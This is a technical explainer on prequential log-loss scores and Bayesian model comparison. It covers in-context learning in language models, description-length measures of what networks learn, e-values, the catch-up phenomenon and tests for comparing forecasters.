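Bornschein and colleagues built an example in which the early forecasts matter. Each of 100,000 images overlaid a red, a green and a blue MNIST digit, and the label was always the red digit. One network received only the red digit, another the red and green, and a third all three. After training on plenty of data, the three networks did about equally well on held-out images. But the network that received only the red digit had a prequential score about 300 nats lower, mostly because of the first 2,000 images, when the others were still learning which digits to ignore.

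The result held for three architectures. Bornschein and colleagues convert the 300 nats into odds of e³⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the red-only model. These are plug-in scores, so the odds compare three training procedures, each with a particular set of inputs, and don't come from averaging over a prior on the weights.

Duplicated data also affect the held-out and prequential scores differently. Suppose a collection contains three copies of every photograph, and a forecaster memorises photographs without learning anything general. If we hold out a random 10%, about 99% of the test photographs have at least one copy in the training set, so the memoriser looks nearly perfect. In the prequential loop, it has to forecast the first copy of each photograph before seeing any other, so its score is about a third of the score for equal probabilities. That is still too good, but a network that has learned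 something general could do much better.

### A language model's loss on its context

A language model is a network that forecasts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, called the *context*. The sum of its log-losses over a text is a prequential score. The weights stay fixed, so the model needs no retraining, and one pass through the text produces every forecast.

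*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) applies the prequential score to *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its context. If the context lists input-output pairs that follow an unknown rule, the model's forecasts of the outputs improve as the list gets longer, although its weights stay fixed. These weights act as the learning procedure, and the network's internal activity after i examples takes the place of the weights that ordinary training would have produced. Training a model to forecast the next token therefore minimises its average prequential score over the sequences it trains on.

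The score is still not a full description length, because a receiver also needs the language model to decode the text, and the summed log-loss leaves out the length of the model's weights. Anyone who compares a language model with a Markov chain on a short text should mention this omission. The text also has to be absent from the language model's training data, because the prequential loop requires a model to forecast each item before it is trained on that item.

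Elmoznino and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective by training pairs of small *transformers*, the network design behind most language models. They trained one of each pair to predict new examples and the other to reproduce examples already in its context. The first did better on new data when contexts were short, and the two did equally well when contexts were long. When the examples came from a noisy line or cubic curve, the transformer trained to reproduce them fitted needlessly complicated curves to the noise.

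A low average score on the training tasks doesn't guarantee a low score on a new one. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples from the code-breaking game Mastermind. Its log-loss was higher than that of a baseline that predicted from the frequencies of the answers so far, and far higher than that of a small transformer trained on such games. This is one task and a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about newer models. On the same game, an ordinary network trained by adjusting its weights overtook the small transformer once there were enough examples.

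### Markov chains of unknown order

For Markov chains, we can work out a Bayesian forecaster's predictions and compare them with a transformer's. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 300 symbols. Half of the sequences came from random first-order chains and half from random third-order chains, with transition probabilities drawn from uniform Dirichlet distributions. A third-order chain can reproduce any first-order chain by ignoring the two older symbols, so third-order frequencies are also valid estimates for a first-order chain, though noisier than first-order frequencies.

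On new first-order sequences, the transformer's forecasts came close to how often each symbol followed the current one, and on new third-order sequences they came close to how often each symbol followed the last three. The same result held for first-order and second-order chains with 200 symbols.

The best forecast in this set-up is an average of the first-order and third-order forecasts, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two orders. These probabilities depend on the marginal likelihood of the sequence under each order, which Deora and colleagues approximate with BIC. With three symbols, a first-order chain has 6 free parameters and a third-order chain has 54, so at 300 symbols their BIC penalties differ by 137 nats. This overstates the true difference, because there are only about eleven symbols per third-order context, but BIC is right to penalize the third-order chain more.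 If the data are third-order, that chain's better fit eventually outweighs its larger penalty.

The preference for the simpler chain depends on the training mixture. When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on third-order chains, it also used third-order frequencies on first-order sequences. A Bayesian who gave first-order chains a prior probability of zero would do the same. The experiments show which frequencies the forecasts follow, but they don't show that the transformer weighs the two orders in exactly Bayesian proportions.

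Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 bit strings whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. On new strings where the two differed, GPT-4 mostly answered with the first bit. We don't know GPT-4's training mixture, so we can't calculate the marginal likelihoods that would predict this choice. Copying the first bit may also just be a more common pattern in text.

### When reordering the examples changes the total

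Reordering independent tosses generally changes a language model's score, because the model's forecasts depend on token positions, whereas an exact Bayesian score stays the same. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian forecasting and ask how much log-loss the dependence on position adds.

If the data come from the Bayesian model's own distribution, the information inequality implies that any other forecaster's expected excess loss on each forecast is at least zero. Its expected excess score is the sum of these losses. In one test, two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, were given 256 random coin tosses and then forecast the next one. Each forecast was mixed with a 1% weight on equal probabilities before scoring, which prevents infinite losses and adds at most 0.0145 bits per item. The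 excess loss was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion.

These small numbers should be compared with what an ideal learner loses at the same point. Not knowing a coin's bias after 256 tosses adds about 0.0028 bits to the expected loss on the next toss. If the smaller model's excess stayed at 0.020 bits per toss, it would total 20 bits over the next 1,000 tosses, compared with about 1.1 bits for the ideal learner. That difference would be enough to distort a close comparison with a simple statistical model.

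For examples with no natural order, part of the excess comes from using a single arbitrary order. Chlon and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts over several orders. If the outcome gets a probability of 0.6 under one order and 0.8 under another, the losses are 0.74 and 0.32 bits, an average of 0.53. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.51 bits. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of the averaged forecast is never greater than the average loss over the orders.

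The gain from averaging over orders varies a lot between tasks. On 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the smaller Qwen model's log-loss by only 0.0023 nats per question. On questions with a set of retrieved passages, averaging over orders of the passages reduced that model's log-loss by 0.10 nats per token, and reduced the log-loss of Llama 3.1, another open model, by about a tenth as much.

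Chlon and colleagues traced the effect to the signals that encode each token's position in a transformer. Small transformers trained without these signals gave the same forecast for every order of the earlier tosses, up to rounding error. But averaging is appropriate only when the order carries no information. In one control task, the first example mattered more than the rest, and interfering with the position signals raised the loss sharply.

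### Regret as a measure of what a network has learned

Blier and Ollivier also suggested using the score to estimate how much information the trained weights contain about the data, by subtracting the final network's total loss on the same labels. The score is the number of bits a receiver needs when the network must learn along the way, and the final network's loss is the number that would be enough for someone who already had the trained weights. Three papers from 2026 develop this idea, but they don't all subtract the same quantity.

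| Quantity | What to subtract from the prequential score of n items |
|---|---|
| Regret of the trained network | The final network's total log-loss on those n items |
| Excess description length | n times the final network's average log-loss on test data |
| Surplus description length | n times the lowest average log-loss that the architecture could reach |

These all differ from the regret used earlier for coins and dice, which is the score minus the loss of the best parameter values in hindsight. Large networks can often memorise every label, so that loss would be almost zero and nearly the whole score would count as regret.

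*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes the version with test data. Its purpose is to find out whether extra training on a task brings out an ability that a language model already had or teaches it a new one. Teaching a new ability should take more bits. The surplus version comes from earlier work by other researchers and requires the lowest reachable loss, which is usually unknown.

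For example, Bornschein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 22,100 nats on 50,000 labels and finished with a test loss of 0.24 nats per image. At that loss, the 50,000 labels would total 12,000 nats, so the excess description length is about 10,100 nats, or 0.3 bits per image.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length is at least zero on average, provided that no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Without this condition, the average can be negative, as when Laplace's rule predicts a fair coin. The rule starts with a forecast of 1/2, which is already perfect. The first toss has a loss of 1 bit and moves the forecast to 2/3 or 1/3, which raises the expected loss on new tosses to 1.085 bits. The excess description length after this toss is therefore 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits.

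They also argue that random labels give an excess description length of zero, because the network can't learn anything from them that helps on new data. This is right if the final forecasts stay close to equal probabilities. But a network that memorises random labels and then makes confident forecasts about new images will have a higher test loss than equal probabilities would give, and its excess description length need not be zero. The measure also depends on the training procedure and the order of the data, as Donoway and colleagues point out. One yes-or-no label can add at most about 1 bit to it, even if the label tells the learner which of a thousand possible rules is right.

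Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the trained network's regret, which needs no test data. They prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the information the final weights carry about the training labels, given the images. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as anyone could give them by inferring them from the weights. Yang and colleagues say this assumption can't be checked directly for real networks.

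The theorem also bounds a smaller quantity than it seems to, because the weights can't carry more information about the labels than the labels contain once the images are known. If every image has only one correct label, both amounts are zero, however much the network has learned about classifying images.

Yang and colleagues then derive two upper bounds on the test error, but neither can ever rule out a test error of 100%. Suppose a network gets all m training items right and all n test items wrong. If we split the m + n items at random, the chance that all the errors land in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The bounds exclude only events rarer than that, because they allow for every possible split.

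Their experiments look more promising. Over 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's test loss and its training loss. But part of this is arithmetic. From the definitions in the table,

$$\text{regret}=\text{excess description length}+n\times(\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}),$$

so the regret contains the gap that it is supposed to predict. The correlation would be more informative if Yang and colleagues had also reported it for the excess description length alone.

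In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used the regret to predict which feature of an image a network will rely on. Their images were MNIST digits with added colours and watermarks that also helped predict the label. For each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was useful, and took the regret as the number of bits needed to learn it. The total log-loss for a feature is then this fixed number of bits plus the remaining loss per item times the number of items N.

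Suppose colour takes 200 bits to learn and leaves a loss of 0.6 bits per item, while shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.4. Colour gives the lower total up to N = 800/0.2 = 4,000 items, and shape does after that. Marty and colleagues predicted this switching point for many versions of the task, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the training-set sizes at which real networks switched features.

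This is the best evidence of the three that regret measures something about what a network learns. But the data were partly artificial, and the theory assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks switched between features gradually. A low regret also doesn't mean that the network has learned the right feature. With few images, the feature that took the fewest bits to learn was colour, which doesn't help once colour no longer predicts the labels.

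## Reading the difference between two scores

On the ten tosses, the fair coin scored 10 bits and the coin of unknown bias scored 10.37. A Bayesian model's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of its marginal likelihood, so if one model scores d bits lower than another, the Bayes factor in its favour is 2^d. The 0.37-bit gap therefore gives a Bayes factor of 1.29 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the odds before the data gives the odds after the data. Someone who began with even odds should now give the fair coin a probability of 56%.

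| Gap in bits | Gap in nats | Bayes factor | Probability of the better-scoring model, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 67% |
| 3.32 | 2.30 | 10 | 91% |
| 6.64 | 4.61 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

On Harold Jeffreys's verbal scale for Bayes factors, a factor below about 3.2 (1.66 bits) is barely worth mentioning, and one above 100 is decisive.

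Many papers report the average log-loss per item, but converting a difference in log-loss to odds requires the total. A difference of 0.001 bits per item adds up to 50 bits over 50,000 items, or odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. The prior odds also matter when there are many candidates. If the fair coin starts with a probability of one half and 1,000 rival models share the other half equally, a rival needs a lead of about 10 bits to become as probable as the fair coin.

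### The gap as a gambler's winnings

Dawid and Vovk describe a way to read the gap that needs no prior odds. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster, at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the forecaster gives heads a probability of p, then £1 on heads pays back 1/p pounds. The gambler's own probability for heads is q, and on every toss the gambler puts a share q of the money on heads and the rest on tails. Whichever side comes up, the gambler's capital is multiplied by q/p for that side. After n items it is

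$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}=2^{\,S_P-S_Q},$$

where $S_P$ and $S_Q$ are the prequential scores of the forecaster and the gambler in bits. A gambler whose system scores 3 bits better has £8.

Suppose the forecaster always says 50% and the gambler starts with £1 and uses Laplace's rule. On HHTHHTHHTH, the gambler's capital after each toss is £1.00, 1.33, 0.67, 0.80, 1.07, 0.61, 0.76, 1.02, 0.61 and 0.78. Dawid and Vovk suggest 1 divided by the largest capital as a measure of how well the forecasts match the outcomes, with small values counting against the forecaster. Here it is 0.75, which is no evidence against the fair coin. Ten straight heads would have turned the £1 into £93.

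Statisticians now call a quantity like this capital an *e-value*. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define it as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis being tested, the *null* hypothesis. When the null is a single distribution P, the ratio q/p qualifies, because

$$E_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_x q(x)=1 .$$

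An *e-process* is a running sequence of such values whose expectation stays at or below 1 even if someone uses the data so far to decide when to stop. The gambler's capital is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies to it:

$$P\!\left(E_n\ge \tfrac1\alpha\ \text{for some }n\right)\le\alpha .$$

If P's forecasts are right, the probability that Q's total ever falls log₂(1/α) bits below P's is at most α. The threshold is 4.32 bits for α = 5% and 6.64 bits for α = 1%. The bound holds however often anyone checks the running totals. By contrast, a conventional 5% test repeated after every toss of a fair coin will eventually reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

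The gambler has to choose the betting rule before seeing the outcomes it will be used on. The second-order Markov chain scored 7.58 bits on the ten tosses, which would have turned £1 into £5.33 against the fair coin. But someone who chose that chain after noticing the repeated HHT can't apply the bound. A gambler can also divide the £1 among several rules at the start. The final capital is then the average of what each rule would have made from the full £1, weighted by its share of the stake.

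A large lead is evidence against P, but not necessarily for Q. Chugg and colleagues give the example of bit strings from standard random number generators, which researchers in 2005 shrank with ordinary compression programs such as zip. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value against the hypothesis of fair coin tosses. But it would be unreasonable to conclude that the generator follows the strange probability distribution implied by zip.

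### When the null model has free parameters

The bound requires the null to be a single forecasting system. *E-values* (2019) points out that Bayes factors are in general not e-values when the null is composite, meaning a model with free parameters.

The two coins show why. Suppose the null says that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias, with a uniform prior, and the rival says it is fair. The Bayes factor for the rival after ten tosses with h heads is $11\binom{10}{h}/2^{10}$. If the coin really is fair, which the null allows, the expected value of this Bayes factor is 1.94. After 1,000 tosses it is about 18. A gambler who bets that the coin is fair therefore expects to make money while the null is true. So we can test the fair coin at any time by watching for a large lead by the flexible model, but a lead by the fair coin doesn't come with the same guarantee. (It would if someone really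 drew the coin's bias at random from the uniform prior.)

Chugg and colleagues describe an e-process for a composite null as the smallest capital across many games, one against each distribution in the null, all played on the same data. If the gambler uses the same rule Q in every game, the smallest capital comes from the game against the parameter value that fits best in hindsight. The base-2 logarithm of the e-value is therefore the null's best-fit log-loss in bits minus Q's prequential score. On the ten tosses, the best fixed bias loses 8.81 bits and the second-order chain scores 7.58, so the e-value is 2.3. The Bayes factor is larger, 6.9, because the null model's score also includes the extra loss from having to learn the bias.

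This method is safe, but evidence accumulates slowly. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) proves that useful e-values exist for very general composite hypotheses, and that the fastest-growing ones are Bayes factors with specially chosen priors. These priors come from an optimisation and needn't resemble anyone's beliefs.

Normalised maximum likelihood fails for a different reason. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), it generally doesn't give an e-process because its normalising sum depends on the planned sample size. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets against a fair coin using normalised maximum likelihood, recomputed for the number of tosses so far. The gambler stops after two tosses if they match and after three if they don't. The expected capital is then £1.005, which is only slightly more than £1 but enough that Ville's inequality no longer applies.

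### Why the running difference says more than the total

The difference between two models' total log-losses shows how much better one forecast the whole sequence than the other, but not which is forecasting better at a given point. To see that, we can plot the difference between their running totals after each item. If we subtract the simpler model's total from the richer model's, the richer model is forecasting better wherever the curve falls, even if the curve is still far above zero.

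Van Erven and colleagues apply the same kinds of Markov chain as in the earlier *Dorian Gray* comparison to Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The book uses 84 different symbols, so a first-order chain has 84 × 83 = 6,972 free parameters and a second-order chain has 585,648. Both have uniform Dirichlet priors.

The first-order chain leads by about 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters. The second-order chain forecasts better from then on, but the total favours the first-order chain until about character 58,000. Over those 32,000 characters, the second-order chain gains an average of 0.23 bits per character.

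Bayesian model averaging has the same problem, because it weights each model's forecast by the model's posterior probability, which depends on the height of the curve. With a 7,200-bit deficit, the second-order chain gets practically zero weight, so the averaged forecast follows the first-order chain until the totals are nearly equal. Van Erven and colleagues trace this to the prior's implicit assumption that one model forecasts best at every sample size.

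The loaded die showed the same delay on a smaller scale, and even one extra parameter can cause it. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and mean 0.1. After about 100 items, a model that estimates the mean forecasts better, on average, than one that fixes it at 0. Leaving out constants, the estimating model's total log-loss catches up after about 650 items, and the fixed model's lead is never more than about 2.6 bits.

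### Switching between models

The *switch distribution* by van Erven and colleagues puts a prior on schedules for using the models. A schedule is a list of pairs $(t_1,k_1),\dots,(t_m,k_m)$, in which model $k_1$ forecasts from item $t_1=1$, model $k_2$ takes over at item $t_2$, and so on. One prior they recommend gives the number of entries $m$ probability $2^{-m}$, chooses the models uniformly, and gives the first switch time $t$ probability $1/(t(t-1))$. The switch distribution averages the forecasts of all schedules, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

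We can work out how much the averaging adds to the score. Using the first-order chain up to character 26,000 and the second-order chain after that has a prior probability of

$$\frac14\times\frac12\times\frac{1}{26{,}000\times 25{,}999}\times\frac12 ,$$

which is 33 bits. The switch distribution therefore scores at most 33 bits worse than someone who knew when to switch, and this is tiny compared with the 7,200 bits at stake. If no switch helps, it scores at most 1 bit worse than ordinary model averaging. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of items times the number of models. The result is itself a forecasting system, so we can compare its prequential score with that of any other model. To select a model with it, one picks the model most likely to be in use for the next item.

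Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, replied that the second-order chain predicts badly at first because its prior is poor. The uniform prior treats each pair of preceding characters separately, so nothing the model has learned from other pairs helps it with a new one. Murray pointed out that the first-order chain would win on short texts even if a second-order chain had generated them, so a Bayesian who believes in the second-order chain should want to know why it loses.

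Language modellers handle this by smoothing, which combines the statistics for a long context with those for shorter ones. Murray ran a smoothed second-order model on the same text. It beat both Markov chains at every length after the first few characters, and the catch-up phenomenon disappeared. It also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits over the first half of the book, or about 0.6 bits per character. This kind of smoothing approximates a hierarchical model, in which the contexts share a prior learned from the data.

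Given Murray's result, a large hump in the running difference is a reason to examine the richer model's prior before drawing any conclusion about the data. A hierarchical prior should be the first remedy if someone knows how to build one. Murray accepts that the hump may be hard to avoid in less studied applications. The switch distribution is a safeguard there that takes little extra computation, because it needs only the models' existing forecasts.

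### A few items that carry the gap

A steep step in the running curve means that one item, or a handful, produced much of the difference. Geweke's *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models* (1994) splits a Bayes factor into its one-step factors to find such items. It compares a GARCH model, in which today's variance is a fixed function of yesterday's variance and yesterday's change, with a stochastic volatility model, in which the variance also has random shocks of its own. The data are daily changes in the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, with 1975 to 1977 as the start-up phase and about 2,200 scored days up to 1986.

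The stochastic volatility model scores 35.17 nats better, a Bayes factor of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1. Four of the 106 months supply almost two thirds of the 35.17 nats. In each, most or nearly all of the month's gain came on a single day with a sudden large change. The outcomes on those four days were 525, 8.7, 584 and 232 times as probable under the stochastic volatility model, which accounts for 20.2 nats of the difference. In a quiet month that Geweke examined, the two models did about equally well.

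Geweke regards the four days as highly informative, which is reasonable because they show that the GARCH model gives sudden jumps too little probability. Without them, the stochastic volatility model would still lead by 15 nats, or about 3 million to 1. It also scored better in every year except 1982. If removing the four days had reversed the result, the comparison would have depended on four observations, any of which might be a recording error.

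The difference between two scores can also mislead when a rare event hasn't occurred in the data. Suppose one forecaster gives a market crash a probability of 1% each day and another gives it 0.1%. The second forecaster gains 0.013 bits on the first each day without a crash and loses 3.3 bits on a crash day, which cancels the gains from about 254 days without one. After a year of 250 trading days without a crash, the second forecaster leads by nearly 10 to 1. If the first forecaster is right, such a year has a probability of 8%.

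Coelho (2026) argues in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the effective sample size in comparisons of this type is the number of rare outcomes rather than the number of observations. Coelho studied forecasts of extreme quantiles and wide prediction intervals, which have their own scores, but the crash example shows the same effect with log-loss. Before interpreting a gap, we can sort the item-by-item differences by size and count how many of the largest we would have to remove for the gap to change sign. We should also check which events the models disagree about and how many of them the data contain.

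### Large odds between two wrong models

If every model is wrong, the gap between their scores can be very large and still be due to chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains this with two models of a coin whose true probability of heads is close to one half. One model gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. Each head moves the gap 2 bits towards the 0.8 model, and each tail moves it 2 bits the other way.

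In 100 tosses of a fair coin, 55 heads and 45 tails would be unremarkable, yet a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 would then lead one that gives it 0.2 by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. The probability that one of the models leads by at least that much is 37%. By symmetry, neither model is closer to the truth, and a second set of 100 tosses could easily favour the other model by a million to 1. This doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of such a lead to at most about one in a million if the losing model is right, because here both models are wrong.

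Two checks expose the problem. The first adds a simple baseline to the comparison. On the 55 heads and 45 tails, a fair coin scores 100 bits, which is better than the two models' 122 and 142. The second compares the actual lead with the lead expected if the winning model were right. The 0.8 model would then lead by an average of 1.2 bits per toss, or 120 bits over 100 tosses, but its actual lead is only 20 bits.

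Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. An influential macroeconomic paper by Smets and Wouters compared a base model of seven economic time series with eight variants that fix certain parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, while the base model, which Smets and Wouters continued to use, had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve the dependence over time, and recomputed the probabilities. In 35% of the resamples some model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level.

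To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions varies from one sample to another. When both models assume the same noise variance σ² and the true variance is σ*², the result in squared nats is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln B)=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2}\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

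Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the two models' best approximations to the true means. The matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ turn the data into fitted values, and the size of their difference measures the flexibility that the models don't share. The variance is therefore large if the models' best approximations differ greatly, if the models are flexible in different directions, or if they assume too little noise.

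Suppose there are 200 observations, the two models' approximations differ by half a noise standard deviation at each, and each model has one coefficient that the other lacks. If the models assume the correct noise variance, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, or 10 bits. If the true noise variance is twice what they assume, the standard deviation is about 15 bits. When both models are equally far from the truth, the log Bayes factor averages zero, so odds of a thousand to 1 in either direction are ordinary.

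Two models that share most of their variables, as in most variable selection, can differ less, so Oelrich and colleagues expect less overconfidence when comparing them. For widely different models, resampling is the most direct check, though it requires recomputing the score for every resample.

### A source that changes

A total can also hide a change in the process that generates the data. Suppose a coin gives heads 30% of the time for 500 tosses and 70% of the time for the next 500, with exactly 150 and 350 heads. The learning coin with a uniform prior is about 55 bits ahead of the fair coin at the halfway point. It then forecasts too few heads for the rest of the sequence and loses its whole lead, finishing at 1,004.7 bits against 1,000. The total therefore favours the fair coin by 25 to 1, although the tosses never came from a fair coin. A learning coin restarted at toss 501 would have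 scored about 890 bits in total.

Here the running curve goes one way for 500 tosses and then the other, much like the catch-up phenomenon. If the models treat the items as independent, we can distinguish catching up from a change in the source by shuffling the data. A hump caused by catching up remains, because it depends on how many items a model has seen, but one caused by a change in the source disappears, because it depends on when the items occurred. In the example, the shuffled curve would mostly stay within a few bits of zero, and the Bayesian total would still be 1,004.7.

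*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) argues that such change is normal in economic data. Agencies redefine what they measure, laws and technologies change, and relations that held ten years ago probably don't hold exactly today. Giacomini and White recommend estimating each model on a *rolling window*, a fixed number of the most recent items, instead of on all the items so far. The resulting total is still a prequential score, but it no longer equals minus the log marginal likelihood.

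### Testing the average difference

We use the e-value to test whether one forecaster's probabilities are right. Often we believe that both forecasters are imperfect and want to know which does better on average. For that, we can treat the item-by-item differences in log-loss as data. If the differences $d_i$ on $n$ items are independent and have standard deviation $s$, their average $\bar d$ has a standard error of about $s/\sqrt n$.

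The ten tosses have a total gap of 0.37 bits with a standard error of about 1.8, so the difference is not significant by this test either. On larger data sets, the two readings can lead to different conclusions. If one model leads by 30 bits over 10,000 items, and the per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the Bayes factor is about a billion to 1. But the standard error of the total is 50 bits, so another sample from the same source could easily favour the other model.

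The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano popularised this kind of test in 1995, with a version that allows the differences to be correlated over time. It assumes that the process producing the differences is stable, that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance, and that the average difference is close to normally distributed. The normal approximation fails when the gap depends on rare events. After 250 days without a crash, the difference between the two crash forecasters is the same 0.013 bits every day, so the estimated standard error is zero and the forecaster who said 0.1% counts as significantly better.

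Coelho proves that this is a general weakness of the test for prediction intervals. When outcomes rarely fall outside the intervals, the probability that the test favours the narrower interval is at least roughly the probability that none do, whichever forecaster is better. Coelho also compared risk models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the remaining days contradicted that result in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious model.

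Giacomini and White ask a more practical question, whether anything known today predicts which forecaster will do better on the next item. The analyst chooses a short list $h_t$ of q quantities known at time t, such as the constant 1 and the latest difference, and computes

$$T=n\,\bar Z^{\top}\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad Z_{t+1}=h_t\,d_{t+1},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the Z's and $\hat\Omega$ is the average of $ZZ^{\top}$. If nothing in the list helps, T has approximately a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, so at the 5% level the threshold is 3.84 for one quantity and 5.99 for two. After a rejection, one can regress the differences on $h_t$, predict the next difference, and use the forecaster with the lower predicted loss.

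The test works even if the data source changes or one model contains the other. But each forecast can use at most a fixed number of past items, so both models have to be scored on a rolling window instead of in the standard prequential loop, where the training data keep growing. Without this limit, a model and a larger one containing it can end up making the same forecasts as their estimates converge, and the score differences then shrink towards zero, leaving nothing to test.

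Both of these tests need a sample size fixed in advance. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* removes that requirement with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one computed after each item. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average difference up to their respective items. The method makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. One application uses squared error to compare the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the intervals indicate that the betting odds were better on average.

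| Question | Method | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Are P's forecasts right? | Score gap as an e-value | P is a single forecasting system, and Q's rule is fixed in advance |
| Which forecaster is better on average? | Diebold–Mariano test | Stable source, fixed sample size, no reliance on rare events |
| Does anything known now predict who does better next? | Giacomini and White | Limited training window, fixed sample size |
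| Who has been better on average so far, checked at any time? | Confidence sequence | Bounded differences between scores |

Log-loss breaks the last condition because it has no upper limit. For categorical data, giving 1% weight to equal probabilities, as in the language-model coin test, restores it. With two outcomes, the loss on each item is then at most 7.6 bits. Coelho's confidence sequence needs only a range for each difference, known before the outcome. With a finite set of categories and no zero probabilities, the two forecasts determine that range, so the method should work for log-loss without changing the forecasts. For densities such as two normal forecasts with different means, the difference has no such limit. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers an approximate method for unbounded scores, but in Coelho's simulations a method of that kind made too many errors when the informative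 outcomes were rare.

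## When another score should decide

The prequential total shows which model forecast a particular sequence best from its first item onwards. People often compute it to answer a different question, such as which trained model to use next year or which tests help predict a disease. Another score, or only part of the same sum, may answer these questions better.

### A trained model to use from now on

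Someone choosing which of several trained models to use cares only about future losses. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood is a poor guide to this choice because it measures how probable the data are under the prior, while future forecasts come from the posterior.

In one experiment, they generated 100 points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model used all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three. Both had normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 on the height of every wave. The three-frequency model couldn't represent the true curve and fitted it much worse. But its log marginal likelihood (higher is better) was 53.8, against 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. The gap of 24.9 nats is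 a Bayes factor of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the three-frequency model.

Averaged over 200 random orders of the data, the nine-frequency model had the lower item-by-item loss once it had seen about 50 points. But its early losses were so large that the three-frequency model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, and a better prior fixes it here too. Lotfi and colleagues had drawn the true wave heights with a standard deviation of 1/d² at frequency d, so the prior was 81 times too wide for the ninth frequency. When they gave the nine-frequency model the right widths, it did well with both few and many points.

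The marginal likelihood correctly penalized the nine-frequency model with its original prior for forecasting the first points badly. But that prior had almost no effect on the forecasts after 100 points, so anyone who used the marginal likelihood to choose a curve to use from then on would have chosen wrongly.

Lotfi and colleagues instead propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the predictions made after a start-up phase. With a start-up phase of 85 points, it strongly favored the nine-frequency model.

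They also ranked 25 image-classification networks of different depths and widths by marginal likelihood and by test accuracy. With a narrow prior on the weights, the two rankings agreed fairly well. As the prior widened, the agreement disappeared and the rankings then became negatively correlated, although the test accuracies hardly changed. The conditional marginal likelihood agreed with test accuracy under both narrow and wide priors.

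This second experiment is harder to interpret because Lotfi and colleagues had to approximate the marginal likelihoods. They used the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around one of its peaks. They show that this can fail badly for a model whose forecasts depend only on the sine of its parameter. As the prior widens, it covers more equally good parameter values, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The approximation counts only one of those values, so its estimate keeps falling. The approximation may therefore partly explain the reversed ranking of the networks. The curve experiment doesn't have this problem because its marginal likelihoods are exact.

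Neither version prevents overfitting when the prior is tuned on the same data. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the prior mean of a regression and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The fitted model was overconfident and wrong outside the range of the training data. They expect the conditional version to have the same weakness, because tuning the prior to maximise it still means fitting the points it scores.

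### Frozen models and models that keep learning

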